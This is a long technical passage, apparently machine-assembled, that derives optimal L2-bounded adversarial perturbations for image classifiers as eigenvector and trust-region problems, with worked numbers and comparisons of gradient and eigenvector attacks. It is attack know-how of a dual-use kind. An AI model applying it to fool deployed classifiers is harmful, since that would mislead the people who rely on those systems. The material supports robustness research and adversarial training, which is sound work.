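# Finding worst-case input perturbations as eigenvectors under an L2 budget

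## The problem and the mathematics it needs

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong because someone has altered it slightly to cause the error. Most of the research concerns images. The original photograph and the altered copy can look identical to a person, yet an image classifier (a neural network that sorts pictures into classes) may label the first correctly and give a confident wrong answer for the second. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this behaviour in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Researchers already knew of such behaviour in other learning algorithms. The team used L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, to search for the change with the smallest Euclidean length that would alter an image's label.

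The problem also has a second form, which fixes the length of the change and maximises the damage:

maximise ℓ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here x is the input, a list of n numbers, and δ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to it. The loss ℓ is larger when the network's answer is worse. The attacker knows the network completely, including its derivatives, and may choose any δ whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) is at most ε, the L2 budget. Finding the δ that exactly maximises the loss is infeasible for most deep networks. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, cite a result that this problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Attackers therefore replace ℓ with a simpler function that they can maximise by formula.

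The problem statement ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so a solution may need clipping to that range. Its objective is to raise the loss, whether or not the predicted class changes. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pseudo-attack" for a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the predicted class.

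### How large the budget is

A common choice is ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image. The same budget also allows a change of 127 levels in a single value.

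RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attack, uses this budget for one of its tracks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the accuracy of the track's 20 models, which date from 2019 to 2024, and found 91.79% on unaltered images and 76.36% under a standard set of attacks. Changes of a couple of grey levels per value thus lowered even these models' accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

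An L2 budget of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing n. Many studies cap the change to each value separately, often at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation that changes every value by this maximum has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget above. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) estimates that a cap of only 3/255 per value permits a length of about 5. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image of that size changes each value by a third of a grey level, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

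### Seven quantities and one small classifier

A classifier with two inputs and two classes is enough to illustrate the mathematics. Let its score for class 1 be 3x₁ + 4x₂ and its score for class 2 always be 0. At the input x = (0.4, 0.2), the scores are (2, 0).

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The scores (2, 0) become the probabilities (0.881, 0.119). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If class 1 is correct, the loss here is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. The KL divergence compares two whole distributions p and q by summing pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) over the classes. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. For p = (0.881, 0.119) and q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.33.

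The other quantities describe how outputs respond to small changes in the input. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Notes and Readings* treats the derivative as a linear map from a small change in the input to the resulting change in the output, to first order. For a function with one output, such as the loss, the gradient g represents this map as a vector with one entry per input. In the example, g = (−0.358, −0.477), so a small increase in either input lowers the loss. For a function with several outputs, such as the scores, the map is represented by the Jacobian matrix J, which has one row per output. In the example, its rows are (3, 4) and (0, 0).

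The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of a single-output function, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Second Derivatives, Bilinear Maps, and Hessian Matrices*. It describes how the gradient changes from point to point. For the example's loss, its rows are (0.945, 1.260) and (1.260, 1.680). In much of machine learning, "Hessian" refers to second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Work on input perturbations needs derivatives with respect to the input, and *SORA* (2026), a recent second-order attack method, also defines g and H this way.

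An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The Hessian above stretches its eigenvector (0.6, 0.8) by a factor of 2.62. Its other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), has eigenvalue 0 because a step in that direction leaves the score for class 1 unchanged.

Gradient and Hessian together give the quadratic model of the loss:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

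### The gradient attack

Drop the second term and the problem has a one-line solution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that gᵀδ is never larger than ‖g‖‖δ‖, with equality only when δ points the same way as g. Inside the budget the linear term can therefore reach ε‖g‖ and no more, and the perturbation that reaches it is

δ = εg/‖g‖.

This is the gradient attack, and it costs a single backward pass through the network.

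With ε = 0.1, the small classifier's gradient attack is δ = (−0.06, −0.08). The linear term predicts that the loss will rise by 0.060, and the quadratic model predicts 0.073. The true rise is 0.074. The probability of class 1 falls only from 0.881 to 0.818, so this is a pseudo-attack in the sense of Wei and colleagues. Changing the class needs a longer step. For a classifier with linear scores, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient, which here is 2/5 = 0.4. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives this formula for a general class of norms.

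When n is large, a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. A perturbation of length ε in a random direction typically changes the linear term by about ε‖g‖/√n, so on a CIFAR-10 image the gradient attack changes that term about 55 times as much as random noise of equal length. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) use this to explain why networks trained on random noise remain vulnerable, because such training smooths the model equally in every direction when the weakness lies in a particular one.

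The best-known version of the attack, the "fast gradient sign method", uses a different budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) caps the change to each pixel at ε, and under that cap the best step for a linear loss is ε times the sign of each entry of g. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a cap of 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. Retraining the deeper network on such examples cut its error rate under attack to 17.9%, whereas retraining it on images with random noise of plus or minus 0.25 at every pixel left it at 86.2%.

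Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and a linear function of many inputs can add up thousands of tiny changes into a large one. The total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, under a per-pixel cap, but more slowly under an L2 budget, where it is εm√n if all the weights have magnitude m.

Later measurements count against the linear explanation in its literal form. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many linear pieces, and directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method tended to cross more of them than random directions did. So the network is not a single linear function between the image and its adversarial version. The gradient attack can still succeed, since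 it only needs g to point in a direction that raises the loss, but the size of the rise it predicts is an extrapolation from the gradient at the original image.

How far g can be trusted depends on curvature. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) starts from the fact that, where the loss is locally convex, the best perturbation lies on the surface of the ball and points along the gradient at its own end point:

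δ* = ε∇ℓ(x + δ*)/‖∇ℓ(x + δ*)‖.

One can solve this equation iteratively, substituting the current δ into the right-hand side to get the next one. If δ starts at 0, the first iteration gives exactly the gradient attack. The paper proves that the iteration converges when the gradient g is nonzero and 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖ is below 1, where ‖H‖ is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. A small budget or a large gradient keeps this ratio low, and strong curvature raises it.

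### Two approximations called "linearised"

Papers describe two different approximations as linearising the problem, and the attacks that follow from them are different. Balda and colleagues derive both.

Linearising the loss replaces ℓ(x + δ) with ℓ(x) + gᵀδ, where g is the gradient at x. This drops all curvature, and the perturbation that maximises the linearised loss under an L2 budget is the gradient attack.

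Linearising the network means replacing its outputs f(x + δ) with f(x) + Jδ and leaving the loss on top as it is. Take the squared loss ‖f(x) − y‖², common where the network predicts numbers and y is the correct answer. Expanding the square gives

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≈ 2(f(x) − y)ᵀJδ + ‖Jδ‖².

The first term on the right is gᵀδ again. The second equals δᵀJᵀJδ, which is quadratic in δ. It appears even though the approximation treats the network as linear, because squaring is nonlinear. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are also nonlinear in the scores, and to second order they give the same kind of expression with a weighting matrix between Jᵀ and J.

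When a network's prediction is almost right, f(x) ≈ y and the first term nearly vanishes. The remaining task, maximizing ‖Jδ‖² within the budget, is an eigenvalue problem. Balda and colleagues give its solution as δ = ±εv, where v is the unit eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a paper on classifying radio signals, uses the same calculation and gives the largest squared change in the outputs as ε²σ_max², where σ_max is the greatest factor by which J can stretch a vector.

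The gradient attack and the eigenvector attack can perturb the input in perpendicular directions. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. The first output depends only on the first input, with slope 3, and the second output depends only on the second input, with slope 1. If the first output matches its target and the second is 0.1 too high, the gradient of the squared loss is (0, 0.2), so the gradient attack uses the whole budget on the second input. The eigenvector attack uses it on the first input, to which the network is more sensitive.

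| Budget ε | Rise in loss, gradient attack | Rise in loss, eigenvector attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.025 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 0.0900 |

The gradient term's contribution to the rise grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term's in proportion to ε², so the eigenvector attack is weaker than the gradient attack at small budgets and stronger at large ones. In this example, the convergence condition above holds for ε below about 0.0056, and direct calculation shows that the gradient attack is exactly optimal up to 0.0125. For most larger budgets, the best perturbation mixes the two directions, so neither attack is quite optimal.

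### When the gradient is zero

In one important case the gradient attack does not exist at all. Suppose the attacker has no correct label and simply wants to move the network's prediction as far as possible from where it now stands. A natural objective is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the perturbation:

D(δ) = Σₖ pₖ(x) ln[pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + δ)].

Only the denominator depends on δ, so the gradient at δ = 0 is −Σₖ pₖ(∇pₖ/pₖ) = −Σₖ ∇pₖ. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the expression vanishes. This happens for every input and every differentiable network that outputs probabilities, so the formula εg/‖g‖ becomes zero divided by zero.

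Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* because they wanted to train networks on unlabeled images. Their argument that the gradient is zero is shorter. D is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, so that point is a minimum. They therefore expanded D to second order, which gives the leading term ½δᵀHδ, where H is now the Hessian of D. Under the budget, this term is largest when δ is the leading eigenvector of H scaled to length ε. They called this δ the virtual adversarial perturbation because the model's own prediction serves as a "virtual" label.

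Balda and colleagues found the same zero gradient with the squared loss when they set y equal to f(x), and suggested taking the gradient at a random point close to x instead. This step computes only a gradient, but it still uses the second-order matrix H, because the gradient of ½δᵀHδ at a point d is Hd. Repeating the step gives a standard method for finding eigenvectors.

For a two-class model like the small classifier, D(δ) is approximately ½p₁p₂(wᵀδ)², where w = (3, 4) is the weight vector. With ε = 0.1, this approximation has a maximum of 0.0131, at both (0.06, 0.08) and (−0.06, −0.08). The true divergences at these points are 0.0116 and 0.0149, respectively. A quadratic form takes the same value at δ and −δ, so an attacker cannot use it to determine which of the two is worse.

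Zhao and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 with the "one-step spectral attack", which uses the eigenvector itself as the attack. They wrote the second-order term with the Fisher matrix, which equals the Hessian of D at δ = 0, computed its first eigenvector, and reversed the sign if the perturbed input did not have a higher loss than the original. Their ε limits the squared length ‖δ‖₂², so their ε = 0.25 corresponds to ε = 0.5 in the notation used here. In 2026, Wei and colleagues used the same quadratic form to generate training examples. They give its maximum as ½ε²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix.

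## Solving the quadratic problem exactly

The maximum ½ε²λ_max that Wei and colleagues give for the Fisher matrix holds for every symmetric matrix with a positive eigenvalue, and the proof takes a few lines. A gradient term makes the problem harder, but it still has an exact solution. The same small example runs through most of this section:

H = diag(4, 1), g = (0.6, 0.8).

Here diag(4, 1) is the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its unit eigenvectors are v₁ = (1, 0), with eigenvalue 4, and v₂ = (0, 1), with eigenvalue 1. The gradient has length 1 and makes an angle of 53.1° with v₁. All gains below are increases in the quadratic model's value, which may differ from the increases in a network's true loss.

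### Without a gradient term

Set g = 0 for now, so that the attacker maximises ½δᵀHδ. For a smooth loss the order of differentiation does not matter, so H is symmetric. A symmetric n × n matrix has n perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ with real eigenvalues, numbered here so that λ₁ = λ_max is the largest. Every perturbation is a combination of these eigenvectors:

δ = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, with cᵢ = vᵢᵀδ.

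The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so all cross terms vanish:

‖δ‖² = Σcᵢ² and δᵀHδ = Σλᵢcᵢ².

Dividing the second sum by the first gives the Rayleigh quotient, δᵀHδ/δᵀδ. This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, since the weights cᵢ²/Σcⱼ² are nonnegative and sum to 1. The average cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, so δᵀHδ ≤ λ_max‖δ‖².

If λ_max is positive, the maximum of ½δᵀHδ under the budget ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε is ½ε²λ_max, reached at δ = ±εv₁, where v₁ is a unit eigenvector for λ_max. If λ_max is zero or negative, no perturbation can raise the quadratic form above zero, so δ = 0 is optimal.

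In the example with ε = 0.1, the maximum is 0.02, at (±0.1, 0). A perturbation of the same length along v₂ gives 0.005, and one halfway between the two axes gives 0.0125.

The proof works only if H is symmetric. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has 0 as its only eigenvalue, but its quotient reaches ½ at δ = (1, 1). A Hessian estimated by finite differences can be slightly asymmetric. Averaging it with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing δᵀHδ for any δ.

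Several eigenvectors may share the largest eigenvalue. With H = diag(4, 4, 1), every vector of length ε in the plane of the first two axes is optimal, and an eigenvalue solver returns an arbitrary direction in that plane. Near-ties cause almost the same ambiguity. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 3.9, replacing v₁ with v₂ reduces the gain by only 2.5%, although the two perturbations are perpendicular. Two runs that return different eigenvectors may therefore achieve the same or nearly the same gain, so it is safer to compare their eigenvalues.

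The sign of δ is ambiguous even when the largest eigenvalue is unique, since replacing δ with −δ leaves every cᵢ² unchanged. In a real network, the two solutions differ in the next term of the Taylor expansion, which is cubic in δ and so has opposite signs at εv₁ and −εv₁. Evaluating the true loss at both points takes two forward passes and shows which is worse.

### With a gradient term

Now restore the gradient. The attacker has to solve

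maximise gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In numerical optimisation this is the trust-region problem. Many algorithms minimise a complicated function by repeatedly minimising a quadratic model of it inside a ball, the trust region, where the model is assumed to be accurate enough. Results for this problem are stated for minimisation, so to apply them to attacks, which maximise, we substitute −H and −g for the matrix and vector.

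Moré and Sorensen, in *Computing a Trust Region Step* (1981), state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. In the notation used here, a perturbation δ within the budget is optimal exactly when there is a number μ such that

- (μI − H)δ = g, where I is the identity matrix;
- μ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ λ_max;
- ‖δ‖ = ε, unless μ = 0.

Geometrically, the equation in the first line means that at the best point on the surface of the ball, the gradient of the model, g + Hδ, must point straight outwards. If it had a component along the surface, moving δ in that direction would increase the model's value further. So g + Hδ = μδ for some μ ≥ 0, which is the fixed-point equation of the previous section applied to a quadratic loss. At ε = 0.1 in the example, the iteration starts from the gradient attack, (0.06, 0.08), and after three more gradient evaluations reaches (0.0712, 0.0702), close to the exact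 optimum of (0.0713, 0.0701).

The outward-pointing condition also holds at points that are not optimal, and μ ≥ λ_max excludes them. To see why, let δ satisfy the first line and let z be any other perturbation. Substituting g = (μI − H)δ into the model and completing the square gives

gᵀz + ½zᵀHz = ½μ‖z‖² + ½gᵀδ − ½(z − δ)ᵀ(μI − H)(z − δ).

When μ ≥ λ_max, the matrix μI − H has no negative eigenvalue, so the last term cannot add anything. The first term is at most ½με². No z inside the budget can therefore gain more than

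½(με² + gᵀδ),

which is what δ itself gains. When μ < λ_max, the last term turns positive for some z on the surface such that z − δ points along v₁ or close to it, and this z beats δ.

If every eigenvalue of H is negative, the model has a peak at δ = −H⁻¹g, and the optimal perturbation leaves part of the budget unused when the ball extends past that peak. With H = diag(−4, −1) and the same gradient, the peak is at δ = (0.15, 0.8), a distance of 0.81 from the input. The maximum gain is therefore 0.365 whether the budget is 1 or 10. If H has at least one positive eigenvalue, the optimum lies on the surface of the ball.

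### How the optimum turns from g towards v₁

In the eigenvector basis the solution separates into one fraction per eigenvector:

δ = Σ [gᵀvᵢ/(μ − λᵢ)] vᵢ.

If the budget binds, the squared length of this vector must equal ε², which gives an equation in the single unknown μ:

Σ (gᵀvᵢ)²/(μ − λᵢ)² = ε².

Numerical analysts call this the secular equation. Above λ_max, its left-hand side decreases steadily towards zero as μ increases. If g has a nonzero component along v₁, the left-hand side also grows without limit as μ approaches λ_max from above, so exactly one solution lies above λ_max.

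The budget affects the direction of δ through the denominators of these fractions. When the budget is small, μ is large compared with the differences between the eigenvalues, so the denominators are nearly equal and δ points almost along g. As the budget grows, μ falls towards λ_max, the first denominator becomes much smaller relative to the others, and δ turns towards v₁.

In the example, the equation is 0.36/(μ − 4)² + 0.64/(μ − 1)² = ε². The gradient attack gains ε + 1.04ε². The eigenvector attack gains 0.6ε + 2ε² if its sign agrees with the gradient, and −0.6ε + 2ε² if not.

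| Budget ε | μ | Optimal δ | Angle to v₁ | Gain, gradient attack | Gain, eigenvector attack | Gain, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102.1 | (0.0061, 0.0079) | 52.3° | 0.010104 | 0.0062 | 0.010105 |
| 0.1 | 12.41 | (0.0713, 0.0701) | 44.5° | 0.1104 | 0.0800 | 0.1115 |
| 0.417 | 5.586 | (0.378, 0.174) | 24.8° | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 4.615 | (0.975, 0.221) | 12.8° | 2.04 | 2.60 | 2.69 |
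| 10 | 4.060 | (9.997, 0.261) | 1.5° | 114.0 | 206.0 | 206.1 |

The two attacks perform equally well when ε + 1.04ε² = 0.6ε + 2ε², which gives ε = 0.4/0.96 ≈ 0.417. At that budget, each reaches 89% of the optimum. At every other budget, the better attack gets closer to the optimum, so in this example an attacker who tries both and keeps the better result always achieves at least 89% of the possible gain.

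For small budgets, the gradient attack's shortfall from the optimum grows like ε³, from about one millionth at ε = 0.01 to 0.0011 at ε = 0.1. The eigenvector attack's shortfall levels off at large budgets because the optimum's component along v₂ approaches 0.8/(4 − 1) ≈ 0.267 and adds at most 0.8²/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.107 to the gain, however large ε becomes. That is negligible compared with a gain of 206, but at ε = 0.1 the eigenvector attack falls 28% short of the optimum.

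### Finding μ

If all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H are known, any one-dimensional root finder can solve the secular equation for μ. When the budget binds, the solution lies between λ_max + |gᵀv₁|/ε and λ_max + ‖g‖/ε. Keeping only the first term of the sum gives the lower limit, and replacing every denominator with the smallest gives the upper one. In the example, at ε = 1, μ lies between 4.6 and 5.

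Moré and Sorensen avoid computing eigenvectors. For a trial value of μ they factorise μI − H into a triangular matrix and its transpose, a step that fails if μ is below λ_max and so also tests the second condition. They then solve for δ and update μ by Newton's method. They do not apply it to ‖δ‖ = ε directly, since ‖δ‖ shoots up near λ_max, but to 1/‖δ‖ = 1/ε, whose left-hand side is almost a straight line in μ. The update is

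μ ← μ + (‖δ‖²/s) × (‖δ‖ − ε)/ε, with s = δᵀ(μI − H)⁻¹δ.

In the example with ε = 1, the first update from μ = 5 gives 4.6027 and the second gives 4.6152, which is correct to four decimal places, up to rounding. In their tests inside an optimisation algorithm, where a rough answer is enough, the program needed 1.6 iterations on average.

The condition μ ≥ λ_max is needed because the secular equation can also have solutions below λ_max. At ε = 1 the example has four solutions: 4.615, 3.362, 1.833 and 0.190. The value 3.362 corresponds to δ = (−0.941, 0.339), a local maximum on the circle where the model gains only 1.53 instead of 2.69. The value 0.190 corresponds to the minimum on the circle, where the model falls by 0.35.

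*Fast & Fair* (Minch, Vu and Warren, 2024), which applies the method to input perturbations, shows the risk. It solves this trust-region problem for each training example to train classifiers on worst-case inputs. It reports reaching the same solutions faster than projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many gradient steps and returns to the ball after each. The algorithm first computes −H⁻¹g and keeps it if it fits the budget. Otherwise it searches for μ by bisection, in an interval that starts at 0 instead of λ_max.

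In the example with ε = 1, −H⁻¹g is (−0.15, −0.8), which has length 0.81 and fits the budget. The algorithm would therefore return it, even though it is the minimum of the model, where the loss falls by 0.365. The risk of this error is smaller in the experiments of Minch and colleagues, which use linear classifiers with a logistic loss. For these classifiers, H has a single nonzero eigenvalue and g points along its eigenvector, so the secular equation has two solutions, λ_max ± ‖g‖/ε. The wrong solution, λ_max − ‖g‖/ε, is negative and therefore outside the search interval as long as ε is below ‖g‖/λ_max. For a general network, the search should start at the larger of 0 and λ_max.

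### The hard case

The argument that one solution lies above λ_max depends on g having a component along v₁. Suppose g is perpendicular to every eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The terms that grow without limit then disappear from the secular equation, and the length of δ approaches a finite value L as μ decreases to λ_max. The equation still has one solution above λ_max if the budget is below L, but for a larger budget, no μ above λ_max makes δ long enough. Moré and Sorensen call this the hard case.

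The solution is to set μ = λ_max and spend what is left of the budget on v₁:

δ = δ_L ± √(ε² − L²) v₁,

where δ_L is the shortest vector that satisfies (λ_maxI − H)δ_L = g, and L is its length. Both signs give the same gain. Orthogonality alone does not make a problem hard, because the budget must also exceed L. Jia and Wang (2021), in *A Comparison of Eigenvalue-Based Algorithms and the Generalized Lanczos Trust-Region Algorithm*, include both requirements in their definition, whereas some other papers mention only the first.

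The two-output network of the previous section is an example. Its squared loss has H = diag(18, 2) and g = (0, 0.2), so the gradient is perpendicular to v₁ = (1, 0). Here L = 0.2/(18 − 2) = 0.0125, and the gradient attack is exactly optimal up to this budget. For larger budgets, the second component of the optimum stays at 0.0125 and the rest of the budget goes into the first component, which can have either sign. At ε = 0.1 the optimum is (±0.0992, 0.0125), which increases the loss by 0.0913, slightly more than the eigenvector attack does.

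If a gradient-based search starts at δ = 0, then g and every later gradient g + Hδ lie on the second axis, so in exact arithmetic the search never moves along v₁, the direction in which the loss curves most. It ends at (0, 0.1) with a third of the possible gain. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids this, since the perturbation almost surely has some component along v₁.

Jia and Wang remark that the hard case rarely occurs in practice, which is true when g has no special structure, because g would then be exactly perpendicular only by coincidence. But the hard case always occurs in label-free attacks on the KL divergence, where g is always zero and therefore perpendicular to everything. Then L = 0, and the formula reduces to δ = ±εv₁. A solver written for ordinary optimisation may treat this as a rare exception or fail on it, and the Newton iteration above breaks down when g =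 0.

A gradient nearly perpendicular to v₁ also causes numerical trouble. The optimum is unique again, and its component along v₁ has the sign of gᵀv₁, but μ lies so close to λ_max that μI − H is almost singular and rounding errors grow. The two signs give almost equal gains in the quadratic model, and the cubic term of the true loss can easily outweigh the difference, so it is worth testing both here too.

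### One eigenvalue problem of twice the size

The iteration for μ can be avoided. In *A constrained eigenvalue problem*, Gander, Golub and von Matt (1989) studied how to minimize a quadratic form on the unit sphere under linear constraints. After eliminating the linear constraints, they reduced the problem to either a secular equation or a quadratic eigenvalue problem, in which the unknown eigenvalue also appears squared. Doubling the size of the matrix turns the quadratic eigenvalue problem into an ordinary one.

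For the attack, the matrix consists of four n × n blocks:

K = [[H, ggᵀ/ε²], [I, H]].

The upper right block is the matrix with entries gᵢgⱼ/ε². Split an eigenvector of K into halves y₁ and y₂, and call its eigenvalue μ. The two rows of blocks then state that

(μI − H)y₁ = g(gᵀy₂)/ε² and (μI − H)y₂ = y₁.

The right-hand side of the first equation is a multiple of g, so if gᵀy₂ is not zero, y₁ is a multiple of the δ that solves (μI − H)δ = g. If we scale the eigenvector so that y₁ = δ, the first equation requires gᵀy₂ = ε². The second equation gives y₂ = (μI − H)⁻¹δ, so gᵀy₂ = δᵀδ. Therefore ‖δ‖² = ε², which is the secular equation. Its solutions are thus eigenvalues of K, and the attacker needs the largest real eigenvalue because of the condition μ ≥ λ_max.

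At ε = 1, the example's K has rows (4, 0, 0.36, 0.48), (0, 1, 0.48, 0.64), (1, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are the four solutions listed earlier, and the largest is 4.615. The first half of the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1, is (0.975, 0.221), as in the table.

K is not symmetric, so some of its eigenvalues can be complex. At ε = 0.1, only two of the four are real, 12.41 and −8.19. This causes no trouble, because Adachi, Iwata and colleagues, in *Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem by a Generalized Eigenvalue Problem* (2017), prove that no complex eigenvalue has a larger real part than the μ of the optimum. A solver that looks for the eigenvalue with the largest real part therefore finds the right one. They recover the perturbation by scaling y₁ to length ε and choosing its sign from gᵀy₂, which in the present notation is

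δ = sign(gᵀy₂) ε y₁/‖y₁‖.

The same calculation detects the hard case, in which y₁ is zero and y₂ is a leading eigenvector of H. A computer returns a tiny y₁ instead of an exact zero, so Adachi and colleagues compute the hard-case solution separately when y₁ is below a threshold near the square root of the machine precision, about 10⁻⁸. They also compute the interior point −H⁻¹g and keep whichever candidate has the better objective value, which guards against the error in the earlier example.

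Gander and colleagues did not recommend the eigenvalue method because in their experiments it was slower and less accurate than solving the secular equation. Adachi and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvalue solvers of the 1980s. With modern solvers, the core of the method takes four lines of MATLAB, and they ran it on sparse problems with up to ten million variables. For a dense H, one eigenvalue problem of size 2n takes about as much computation as eight iterations of size n. Newton's method usually needs fewer, so the block matrix is attractive mainly because it is simple and requires a single, predictable computation. Jia and Wang add that earlier speed comparisons were unfair because the competing programs stopped at different accuracies. When they matched the accuracies, they found the eigenvalue methods competitive with a standard iterative solver.

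For a CIFAR-10 image, K has 6,144 rows, which an ordinary computer can handle. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, and H alone would fill about 180 gigabytes in double precision. Solvers for inputs of that size use only products of H with vectors.

### Two losses that are exactly quadratic

The quadratic model is an approximation for most networks but is exact for two standard statistical models, for which the solution above is the true worst case at every budget.

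The simpler of them is linear regression. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, analyse a model that predicts a number y as xᵀθ, with weights θ and loss ½(y − xᵀθ)², under an L2 budget on the input. Let r = y − xᵀθ be the prediction error. Then

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = −r θᵀδ + ½(θᵀδ)²,

with no further terms. The gradient is −rθ and the Hessian is θθᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖θ‖², with eigenvector θ/‖θ‖. Both attacks therefore use the same line, and both are optimal if the eigenvector attack takes the sign that increases the error. The worst-case loss is

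½(|r| + ε‖θ‖)².

With θ = (3, 4), an error of 1 and a budget of 0.1, the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125. If the error is zero, the gradient is zero and both signs of the perturbation increase the loss equally.

Javanmard and colleagues also average over random inputs whose entries are independent standard normal variables, with normally distributed noise in y. The error r is then normal with some standard deviation s, and the mean of |r| is s√(2/π). The expected squared error under attack, leaving out their division by the number of inputs, becomes

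s² + 2√(2/π) s ε‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖².

For s = 1, ‖θ‖ = 5 and ε = 0.1, it is 2.05, about double the value without an attack. The middle term, from the gradient, adds 0.80, and the curvature term adds 0.25.

In the other exact case, the two attacks generally have different directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, study two classes of data that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix Σ. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to an input x under its correct class. With m for the mean of that class, it equals

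½(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) + constant.

So H = Σ⁻¹ and g = Σ⁻¹(x − m). The leading eigenvector of H is the direction in which the data vary least, because a step of given length is most surprising there. Ilyas and colleagues derive the optimal perturbation with a Lagrange multiplier and obtain

δ = (μI − Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Σ⁻¹(x − m),

with μ chosen so that ‖δ‖ = ε. This is the trust-region solution, except that their lemma leaves out the condition μ ≥ λ_max, without which the length requirement can select the wrong point. A matching condition does appear in their first theorem, which replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the perturbation.

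The running example is a case of this model with Σ = diag(0.25, 1), so the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. The input is at x − m = (0.15, 0.8), which gives H = diag(4, 1) and g = (0.6, 0.8), and every gain in the table is exact. With a budget of 1, the optimal perturbation moves the input by almost two standard deviations along the first axis and by 0.22 along the second, dividing its probability density by 14.7. The gradient attack divides it by 7.7. The formula of Ilyas and colleagues with μ = 3.362 also yields a perturbation of length 1, but it divides the density by only 4.6.

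A perturbation that exactly maximises this loss need not be the best one for causing a misclassification. The classifier in their model decides by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹m, so the shortest path to the other class runs along Σ⁻¹m for every x. The loss-maximising perturbation instead depends on x − m and makes the input improbable under its own class. It may even move the input further from the decision boundary.

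## Choosing between the loss Hessian, the Fisher matrix and the Jacobian

The eigenvector solution works for any symmetric matrix with a positive eigenvalue, so the attacker must first choose a matrix. The quantity the attacker wants to increase determines that choice. Each row below gives the gradient g and the matrix M of the quadratic model gᵀδ + ½δᵀMδ for one such quantity.

| Quantity to increase | Gradient g | Matrix M |
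|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the correct label | Jᵀ(p − y) | F + curvature of the scores |
| KL divergence from the current prediction | 0 | F |
| Squared error ‖f(x + δ) − y‖² | 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y) | 2JᵀJ + curvature of the outputs |
| Squared output change ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² | 0 | 2JᵀJ |

For a classifier, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y is the one-hot vector for the correct class, and J is the Jacobian of the scores. For a regression network, y is the correct output and J is the Jacobian of the outputs f. Many papers drop the curvature terms, which is exact for some networks but very inaccurate for others.

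### The two parts of the loss Hessian

The scores that a classifier passes to softmax are its logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

ℓ = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) − Σₖ yₖzₖ.

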